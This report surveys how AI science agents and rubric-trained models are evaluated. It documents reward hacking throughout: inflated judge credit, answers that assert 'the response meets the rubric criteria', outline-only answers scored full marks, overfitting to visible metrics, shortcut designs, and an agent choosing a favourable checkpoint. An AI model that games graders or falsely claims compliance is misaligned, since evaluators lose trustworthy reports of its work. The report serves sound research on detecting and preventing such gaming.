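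Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, shows how misleading a simple correlation between answer length and score can be. Six judges graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, using a rubric that included the official answer where one existed. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Lin argues that a longer answer to a given question usually covers more of the rubric, and that the judges were rewarding coverage. With only two models compared, however, a preference for length could have hidden slightly weaker content in Sonnet 5's answers.

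Lin also removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, the judges agreed as well as before. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable, went from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. An answer key therefore makes judges more consistent and less generous. It may also keep them from rewarding length, but Lin compared lengths only with the full rubric.

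Length bias is not universal. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), length and score correlated at 0.15 or less, and GPT-5's answers, two to four times as long as those of smaller models, earned no extra credit for their length. Using human graders does not reliably remove the bias. On one set of student essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and at 0.47 with a Llama model's scores, though on another set the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than the humans.

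An evaluator can correct for length statistically, but this also lowers the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete. For a scientific agent, it is probably better to list in advance the details that a replication needs and check each one against the logs and files. Extra pages then don't raise the score, and a misreported temperature fails the check if the log records the correct one.

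### Efficiency: stopping before the check

Efficiency should reward an agent that reaches the same result with less time, money or material. But the easiest way to score well is to do less, for example by leaving out controls or submitting the first plausible theory. Replications are an obvious thing to cut, because repeating an experiment and confirming the first result uses resources without improving the agent's answer, even though it gives readers more reason to believe that answer.

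Suppose each experiment lowers the agent's score by one point, and repeating the best one has a 10% chance of exposing a lucky reading and so preventing an eight-point loss. The repeat gains 0.8 points on average, less than the one point deducted for running it, so an agent that maximises its score will skip it, even though a scientist who has to build on the result might well want it.

In Rowstron and Chadha's Alloy benchmark, a materials task, an agent chooses the proportions of 40 base compounds, and each experiment returns noisy estimates of conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. The agent is scored out of 100 on the quality of the material it chooses, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers the score.

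Among agents that could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run. GPT-5.4 used about 35, and only about 22.5 when it could also keep notes on strategy from earlier runs. Which agent did better depends on how many points are deducted for each experiment. If the deduction were 0.1 points, Gemini 3.1's materials would have to score about 12.4 points higher than GPT-5.4's to make up for 124 more experiments. At 0.01 points, a lead of 1.24 would be enough.

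The Alloy benchmark does leave some room for careful work. An agent has a reason to use some of its free experiments to repeat a promising measurement, because lucky readings don't count in the final score.

Rowstron and Chadha also report the score divided by running time for Albert, their rule-discovery benchmark. They warn that a fast model with shallow theories may look efficient on easy tasks and then fail on problems that need deeper experiments. Dividing by time makes this especially likely. Suppose an agent finds two of five rules in 10 minutes and would need another 50 minutes to find the other three. If it stops after 10 minutes, it scores 0.4/10 = 0.04 per minute. If it continues until it has found all five, it scores 1/60, or about 0.017 per minute, which is less than half as much.

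The same method can also take several times longer to run on one machine than on another. For this reason, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, tell the builders of their research tasks to measure efficiency by quantities such as training steps or the number of model parameters.

### Cost beside the score, and cost inside it

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than 2,400 research problems from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps cost out of each agent's score and reports the average cost per problem, in dollars, next to it. It calculates all costs from the same price list, so a later price cut doesn't make newer entries look more efficient. The leaderboard also marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

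Cost is worth showing because an agent can raise its accuracy by spending more. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), the announcement of the suite, notes that running a system many times and taking a vote increases both accuracy and cost. A table that showed only scores would make this gain look like skill, though anyone could get it by paying for more runs.

In the 2025 results, the best agent scored 53.0%. A simple agent running on GPT-5 mini scored 32% at $0.04 per problem, less than a tenth of the cost of the best performers. A laboratory with thousands of routine questions might choose the cheaper agent, and one with a single important question would probably choose the higher-scoring one. A composite score would give both laboratories the same ranking.

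Bragg and colleagues also found that some models costing 3 to 25 times less per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) made an agent twice as expensive to run as a stronger model did, because they took more steps or got stuck in loops. The models are old, but the finding is a good reason to measure the cost of whole runs. AstaBench's dollar figures cover only language model use, so a similar table for laboratory work would also need columns for materials and instrument time.

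Resource use belongs in the score when experiments consume something scarce, such as biopsy tissue or nights on a telescope. Deciding how to use it is then part of the scientific skill the evaluator wants to measure. Even so, a fixed budget is often safer than a penalty for each experiment, because the agent can use whatever remains for checks without losing points.

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) includes a task with such a budget. A research agent must work out which variables in a network cause which others, and it can intervene on only a limited number of them. Samanta and colleagues trained a model to choose the agent's next investigation, then compared the agent with its untrained version. Both could see a provisional score while working and faced a separate final test. In one case, the trained agent had narrowed its errors to three links.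 It chose two interventions that together revealed how to correct all three, and scored 1.0 on the final test. The untrained agent kept launching broad searches that ran out of time, and finished at 0.833. The budget rewarded good choices here without a separate efficiency term.

### Optimality as closeness to a reference

The best possible solution to a research problem is rarely known, so evaluators grade optimality against a measurable substitute, such as an expert's method or published result. The easiest way for an agent to match it is to imitate the method or tune the settings until it reproduces the published number.

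Scoring an agent by how close its result is to a published one does little harm if the task is to replicate that result, but on an open problem it penalises every valid alternative, including better ones. Suppose a published method classifies 80% of cases correctly. A new method that reaches 85% would get the same score as one that reaches 75%, because both are five points from the published number.

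Lu and colleagues forbid this kind of scoring in Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks that AI agents built from machine-learning papers. For each paper, the builders first reproduce the method, often at a smaller scale. Another agent can then try to improve on it, or to solve the same problem without seeing it. The score must measure what the paper tried to improve, such as accuracy or robustness, and never how closely the new result agrees with the old one. A checking program enforces the rule by rejecting metric names such as "deviation" and "vs_paper". This safeguard is weak because a builder could rename the metric, but it makes the rule hard to break by accident.

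The resulting score, called Frontier-Normalized Improvement, is

FNI = 100 × Σ w_c δ_c / (σ_c b).

For each metric c, δ_c is the gain over the reproduced method, w_c is the weight, and σ_c is the spread of results among a fixed group of leading models. The constant b scales the scores so that the group's average distance from zero is 100. An FNI of zero means the agent's result matches the reproduced method's, and the score has no upper limit. On ten tasks with modest computing needs, agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they could see it and 74% when they could not. Many of these comparisons are with scaled-down reproductions, so they don't show that the agents would beat the original researchers' full experiments that often.

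Without a reference method, an evaluator also needs rules about what counts as solving the same problem. Lu and colleagues fix the model size, data or computing budget when these are not the subject of the research, because otherwise an agent could win by using more of them. In a task from Samanta and colleagues, agents had to improve a network that applies the same block repeatedly. The trained agent replaced the design with a shortcut suited to the practice problems and reached 0.985 on the provisional score, but the final test marked its program invalid and gave it zero. The untrained agent kept the intended design and scored 0.809. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that a programming error could also have caused the zero.

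### Optimality as the maximum of a metric

The other substitute for the best solution is the highest value of a chosen metric. This leaves the agent free to find its own method but encourages overfitting, in which the agent exploits peculiarities of the test data or errors in the metric.

Samanta and colleagues describe a trained agent that was looking for an equation for a chemical reaction. It found a complicated formula containing a constant estimated from the edge of the observed data. In its instructions for the next step, the agent warned that the formula might fail outside that range. But the formula cut the error on the visible validation data from 6.89 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.08 × 10⁻⁷, so the agent submitted it, and it scored zero on the final test. The untrained agent used a simpler equation and scored 0.9998. Nothing in the visible score gave the trained agent a reason to act on its warning.

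Hidden test data is the usual protection against overfitting. In Scientist World, a typical task has 16 visible metrics and 16 hidden ones, and a large gap between the two halves suggests overfitting. The hidden half must be about equally difficult, or even methods that don't overfit will show a gap. However, the final FNI is the average of the two halves, so an agent that gains 80 points on the visible half and nothing on the hidden one still gets 40 and appears to have beaten the paper. Ranking agents on the hidden half alone would remove the reward for overfitting to the visible half.

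Hidden data doesn't help if the metric leaves out something important. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with SAGA, a system that revises its objectives during the research. An inner loop searches for the best solutions under the current objectives. An outer loop examines those solutions for defects, proposes new objectives or weights, and writes the code to score them. Scientists can take part in these decisions or leave them to the system.

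One example is a chemical plant that separates butanol from water. A system that maximised only product purity could add equipment that did not improve purity, because the score did not penalise unnecessary equipment. SAGA added objectives such as capital cost, and its designs became cheaper while purity stayed close to ideal.

In a search for antibiotics against *E. coli*, SAGA initially aimed for high predicted activity and low toxicity while avoiding known structures. A version with fixed objectives increased predicted activity so much that its molecules became less suitable as drugs. The full system detected that suitability was falling as activity rose, and that many of its top molecules contained groups the body would break down quickly. It added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug suitability, and more of its candidates then passed the researchers' computer-based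 criteria.

Du and colleagues made 28 of the molecules and tested them in the laboratory. Four strongly inhibited the bacteria when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane more permeable, and one of the four also showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. All 28 molecules came from SAGA, so the test can't show that revising the objectives produced better molecules than keeping them fixed.

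A related experiment gives some support to the revised score. Of 24 small antibody fragments designed by SAGA, three bound to their target. SAGA's composite score separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), while no single metric did so at the usual 5% level. With only three successes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a composite can sometimes predict a laboratory result better than the individual metrics in it.

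An agent can use revised objectives to guide its search, but its grade should come from a test that it doesn't control. If the revised objectives determined the grade, the agent could replace a hard goal with an easy one.

### When more data no longer separates rival laws

In the physics tasks that Samanta and colleagues took from DiscoverPhysics, agents had 15 rounds of experiments to find the law of a simulated world. In one world, the trained agent reported an inverse-square force early. It then used its remaining rounds to collect more varied particle paths, which raised a visible measure called "trajectory shaping quality". Six of these rounds raised it by only 0.006, and the new data no longer helped distinguish rival laws. The agent scored 0.00085 on the final test. The untrained agent checked how the force changed with distance, sign and magnitude, confirmed the inverse-square law,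 and scored 1.000.

The extra experiments clearly wasted the budget, but they may not explain the low score. The researchers do not say how an agent that had found the law finished so far from it. Continuing to experiment was also defensible at first, since more varied data could have exposed a hidden flaw.

In another world, the same willingness to continue improved the score. Both agents had a plausible law, but neither knew exactly how the force depended on a property of the second particle. The untrained agent stopped with 14 rounds left and scored 0.005. The trained agent varied that property while holding everything else fixed, found that the force was inversely proportional to it and not to its square root, and scored 1.000. Over 100 pairs of runs, the trained agent did better in 65 and the untrained one in 26, with nine ties. Perfect scores rose only from eight to ten, so most of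 the improvement was in partial recovery of the laws.

A penalty for each experiment would have discouraged the wasted rounds in the first world, but it would also have rewarded the untrained agent for stopping early with the wrong law in the second. Samanta and colleagues propose requiring the agent to state, before each resource-intensive experiment, which rival laws the result could distinguish, but they have not yet tested this rule.

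## What agents learn when trained on rubric scores

Samanta's agents could see a score and sometimes pursued it instead of the task. A model trained on rubric scores can carry this habit from one task to the next.

### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, to open questions in medicine and science. All the training studies below use a version of the same method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has five steps:

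1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge marks each criterion in the question's rubric as met or not met.
3. A program turns the marks into a weighted sum between 0 and 1, which is the answer's reward R.
4. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. Answer i gets the advantage Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation.
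5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Their advantages are 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. If the judge wrongly marks the last answer as meeting the five-point criterion, its reward rises to 0.8 and its advantage to 0.14, so training slightly encourages an answer that it should have discouraged. The advantage of the second answer, which deserved its 0.8, falls from 0.56 to 0.14.

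### Wrong credit from the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. The judge can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and the rubric can leave out something important.

One study trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. Each field had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with everything else kept the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

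Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For criterion k of question i, let N be 1 if the credit is new and J be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With w as the criterion's weight,

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

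where both sums run over all questions and criteria. The results were:

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

According to the panel, most of the new credit given late in training under the weak judge was undeserved. Models two and four times as large showed the same pattern in medicine.

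Mistakes by the judge can make up a rising share of the new credit even if they are no more frequent than before, because the model may be running out of real improvements. But the model trained under the weak judge also got worse on an outside measure, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but their scores work out at 19%.) Under the strong judge, the model reached 0.316 by step 450.

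The weak judge's own scores gave no warning, because they kept rising almost to the end. The panel did, but it is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable the same model found those answers when it saw only the question. The difference is

Δ = average (log-probability given the question alone − log-probability given the question and the rubric),

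per token. It moves up towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them.

In this experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical criteria. After training under the weak judge, but without seeing the criteria, it never scored above 0.38. The comparison is a little unfair, since many criteria state the required fact outright and the model could copy it. Still, much of what the model learned in training was probably what graders look for rather than new medicine.

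The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion required explanations of at least three items, and the judge accepted several examples without them |
| Reading in something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | The answer made a recommendation but omitted the required reason for it |
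| Checking the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer named a related concept, and the judge treated it as the required one |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge will therefore probably make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. An evaluator could also prevent many errors of the first type by splitting any criterion that asks for several things into separate criteria.

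Measured against human experts' marks, the panel's members had F1 scores (averaged over passes and fails) of 0.79 to 0.81, and the strong training judge had 0.80. The panel therefore also makes mistakes, and some of the 15–28% of new credit it rejected from training with the strong judge may have been deserved.

### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To see how much this mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

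The ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had also grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from these rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. An answer that met all the presence-based criteria and failed all the others would score about 0.90, while an accurate answer that met half of them and all the others would score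 only 0.54.

Presence-based criteria test some knowledge. More than half of their weight was on specific statements, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A model has to know this to write it, but it loses few or no points for adding false statements around it. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

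This result calls for caution because the graders without a rubric were not neutral. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The evidence on presence-based criteria is also correlational. As answers met more of these criteria over training, they also became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting the criteria (r = −0.01), so the trained model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The additional errors still make it harder for a patient to find the right advice.

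Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that all the judges were language models, which may share blind spots, and that they had the resources for only one training run per setup. The most direct test would be to add penalties or shift weight away from presence-based criteria and train again, which they leave to future work. Overall quality fell less under the strong judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak judge.

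### Answers that assert their own correctness

A model can also earn credit without supplying any of the required content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first had a small model imitate answers from a larger one that was given the rubrics and told to maximise the score. They then trained the small model on rubric rewards for science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

After 600 steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers as claiming to be correct, complete or in line with the rubric. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The model wrote that it had derived the distribution, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

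The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers, ignoring such claims and quoting the text that met each criterion. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The original marks had also become less useful for training, because all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of the groups.

The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score in the larger model's prompt. The small model learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and scored 30 out of 30.

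A different preparation seems to have avoided this behaviour. Another copy of the small model wrote its own answers and was trained to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of the larger model, which could see the rubric. After the same reward training, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The change was small partly because the researchers regraded only flagged answers. They suggest that the first copy learned to claim compliance from the answers it imitated, and that the rewards then reinforced those claims. If so, the examples a model sees before reward training can influence which loophole it finds.

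The same trick can fool a judge who reads only an agent's report. PAPERBENCHX's rule that only regenerated files count as evidence would prevent this, at least for claims that a file can support.

### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to keep a model from relying on any single criterion. At each training step they ignore a random share f of the criteria and calculate the reward from the rest:

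R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ.

Here sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k, wₖ is the criterion's weight, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All the answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. If a model has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this satisfies "well-organized", it gets no reward from that criterion on the steps that leave it out. On average, dropout favours the same answers as the full rubric, but it makes the reward noisier, especially for answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion.

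They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, its scores rose and then fell while the training judge's kept rising, as had happened with learned reward models before rubrics. For the largest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores out of 100 were:

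| Field | Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised late scores by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, so it slowed the decline without stopping it. Stopping the training in time would have helped more. On science, the model trained with the full rubric peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. A developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger judge should probably use them first to decide when to stop training, and treat dropout as an extra.

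The medical gains may also be partly due to chance. Most setups had only one run, but Yang and colleagues ran the medium-sized medical model with 50% dropout twice. Training with the full rubric averaged about the same as one of these runs, which scored 23.1, and three points below the other, which scored 26.2. The science gain for the largest model is bigger than the difference between those two runs.

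Duplicate criteria weaken dropout, which removes rubric criteria at random. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. In the reported comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, although ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs of the medium-sized medical model.

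For a scientific agent, random dropout would sometimes remove the integrity criterion, and fabrication would not be penalized on those steps. Yang and colleagues mention, but have not tested, a version that never drops certain criteria. Integrity would be an obvious one to keep.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer could also place Paris in Asia and still get full credit. If a second model confirms that the flaw is serious, a third revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses credit. The system repeats this for up to seven rounds.

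RubricArmor's rubrics favoured the better answer 77.09% of the time on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. That was 3.12 percentage points more than the best competing method and about seven more than rubrics that a language model wrote in one go. On one benchmark the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria, not more of them. The figure fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answer.

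They then trained three small models on ordinary chat requests with rewards from several kinds of rubric. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. The evidence that they reduce reward hacking is indirect. The models trained on them scored highest on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests they weren't winning just by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

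The method would take more work to apply to a scientific agent, because the attacking model would need to produce a convincing bad run, with code, logs and files. But the failed runs in BIABench could serve as ready-made attacks, since they earned good process scores even though their results were worthless.

### Research plans and replications

The results for research agents are more encouraging. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. In the machine learning domain, the model trained on one research goal from each of 6,872 papers, with ten grading criteria per goal. A copy of the model, kept fixed during training, graded the plans.

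For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan for the required content and listed which of seven general guidelines it violated, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or contradicting the rest of the plan. A criterion counted as met only if that list was empty. In early experiments the plans became much longer, so the researchers set a strict length limit and penalised plans that exceeded it. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

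Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. This is better evidence of the gains than another rubric score, although nobody carried out the plans to see which worked. For medical papers and recent preprints in other fields, the reported improvement of 12–22% is based on scores from other language models using the same kind of rubric, so it can't reveal faults that the rubrics miss.

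The experts' preference is somewhat surprising because the grader may be lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model or a close relative as a judge, and it wrongly passed 37.1% of the medical criteria it marked and 31.0% of the science criteria. Even a lenient judge can apparently guide training usefully, perhaps because the guidelines and the length limit blocked the easiest ways to inflate the score in this study.

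*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* is closer to this report's subject because its agent, Faraday, runs experiments. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. Its tasks come from Replica, a collection of 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to science. For each task, Faraday has one hour to recreate a missing figure, using one-seventh of a graphics processor.

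Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubrics without seeing the figure. They cover five dimensions: the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, use of computing time, and integrity. The score is the plain average of the five, so integrity has a weight of 0.20, as in the running example. The judge, Codex with GPT-5.5, has ten minutes to examine the original figure, the code and the full record of the run, and it can rerun the code. During training, Faraday's developers average three gradings of each run to reduce noise.

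By this judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks like those it had trained on and on 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. But the same judge had supplied the training reward, and Mahmoud and colleagues showed that such scores can rise without a matching improvement, so the human checks are important.

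In the first check, researchers with PhDs and PhD students ranked runs by their own standards. Their rankings correlated with the judge's at only 0.19 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.30 between two humans. Both figures are probably lower than usual because the developers chose tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed most with a simpler judge. In the second check, people preferred Faraday's run to both competitors' in 29 of 41 cases. The developers had picked cases in which the judge gave Faraday a clear lead, and they acknowledge that the result can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

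Some individual runs show improvements in the work itself, not only in the report, though they come from the tasks on which Faraday had its largest leads. In a task that involved training a small neural network to keep time, the coding agent tried to build the network by hand after training had failed. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. Codex, working alone on the same task, steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a favourable checkpoint. Faraday also repeated each condition of a materials experiment five times and reported the spread, while Codex ran each once. On integrity alone, however, the judge rated Faraday about equal to Claude.

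### From short answers to long experiments

Some of the problems with short answers should be smaller for agents that run experiments. Mahmoud's and Wang's judges had only the text, whereas Faraday's judge could open files and rerun code, which makes an unsupported claim of success much easier to catch. The weak judge in Mahmoud's study, GPT-4o-mini, is also old, and current judges should make fewer errors.

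However, a stronger judge still scores only the criteria in the rubric, and it can miss more in a long run. Ten minutes is little time to inspect an hour of work, and a judge can't rerun an experiment that took weeks.

Faraday may also have behaved well partly because it had less training. Mahmoud's medical model learned from about a million scored answers (12,519 questions, 16 answers each, five times over). Faraday's developers scored 80 runs at each step and report data up to about step 460, or roughly 37,000 runs. A long run contains many more decisions than a short answer, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but Faraday has had far fewer chances to find a loophole and be rewarded for using it. Its developers suggest that judging a whole run afterwards may be harder to exploit than a reward defined in advance, because the target is less fixed, but they say it remains to be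 seen whether this holds at larger scale.

During training, a developer could set aside tasks with known results and regularly score the agent on them without using those scores as rewards. If the rubric reward keeps rising after these scores stop improving, the developer should stop training or repair the rubric.

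## Other ways to combine the criteria

Developers usually repair a rubric by rewriting its criteria, but they can also keep the criteria and weights and change the rule that combines the scores into a total.

### Run A and Run B rescored

The main alternatives to the weighted sum S are:

- *Gate*: the total is S if a chosen score reaches a threshold, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Cap*: the total is S, but it cannot exceed a fixed limit if a chosen score is too low.
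- *Weighted geometric mean*: s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ. A plain product leaves out the weights.
- *Weighted harmonic mean*: 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ).
- *Minimum*: the total is the lowest of the scores.
- *Groups that must all hold*: a group of criteria earns its combined weight only if every criterion in it passes.

The table applies these methods to the two invented runs, the accurate but slow Run A and the well-documented but mostly wrong Run B. The gate requires an accuracy of at least 0.5, and the cap limits the total to 0.30 if accuracy is below 0.3. Accuracy and integrity form one group, the remaining three criteria form the other, and the pass mark is 0.5. In the last column, Run A's efficiency drops from 0.2 to 0.02 and everything else stays the same.

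| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run A, much slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gate on accuracy | 0.64 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Cap on accuracy | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Plain product | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.0014 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Two groups | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The geometric mean puts Run A ahead, but only while Run A's efficiency stays above about 0.13. If its efficiency drops to 0.02, its total falls to 0.39 and Run B wins again, even though Run A still gets everything right and has only become slower. Under the weighted sum, the same drop in efficiency lowers Run A's total by less than 0.03 points.

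This happens because a small change in score i affects the geometric mean in proportion to wᵢ/sᵢ, so a criterion counts for more as its score falls. In the slower Run A, that ratio is 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 for efficiency and 0.40/1.0 = 0.40 for accuracy. A small change in efficiency therefore affects the total almost 19 times as much as an equal change in accuracy. If the agent doubled its efficiency to 0.04, its accuracy could fall from 1.0 to 0.77 without lowering the total.

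The geometric and harmonic means prevent high scores from compensating for the lowest one, even if that criterion matters little. With gates and groups, the evaluator chooses which criteria to protect in this way, and can choose badly. If efficiency shared a group with accuracy, and the other three criteria formed the second group, Run A would score 0 and Run B 0.45. For a scientific agent, the obvious criteria to protect are accuracy and integrity, not efficiency, since slowness rarely makes a correct result worthless.

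Even a well-chosen gate protects a criterion only up to its threshold. If Run B's accuracy rose to 0.5, the run would pass the gate with a total of 0.78 and beat Run A, although half of its results would still be wrong.

### Training with grouped criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the combining rule changes what a model learns. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with about 20 to 30 criteria each, using a weighted sum as the reward. It then measures two qualities on the medical benchmark HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on a detailed rubric for each conversation, similar to the rubrics used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria that were never used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both.

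Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case.

Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. Here the researchers instead changed how the criteria were combined. Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. If qᵢ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, group k has the score and weight

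gₖ = product of its qᵢ, Wₖ = sum of its |wᵢ|,

and the reward is

R = Σ Wₖgₖ / Σ Wₖ.

Suppose a group of three criteria carries 40% of the weight, awarded only if all three are met, and the model meets each criterion independently. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, increasing its chance of meeting the third raises the expected reward at a rate of 0.40 × 0.9² = 0.32. If it meets them only 20% of the time, the rate is 0.40 × 0.2² = 0.016. Meeting one easy criterion while usually missing the other two therefore adds almost nothing to the expected reward.

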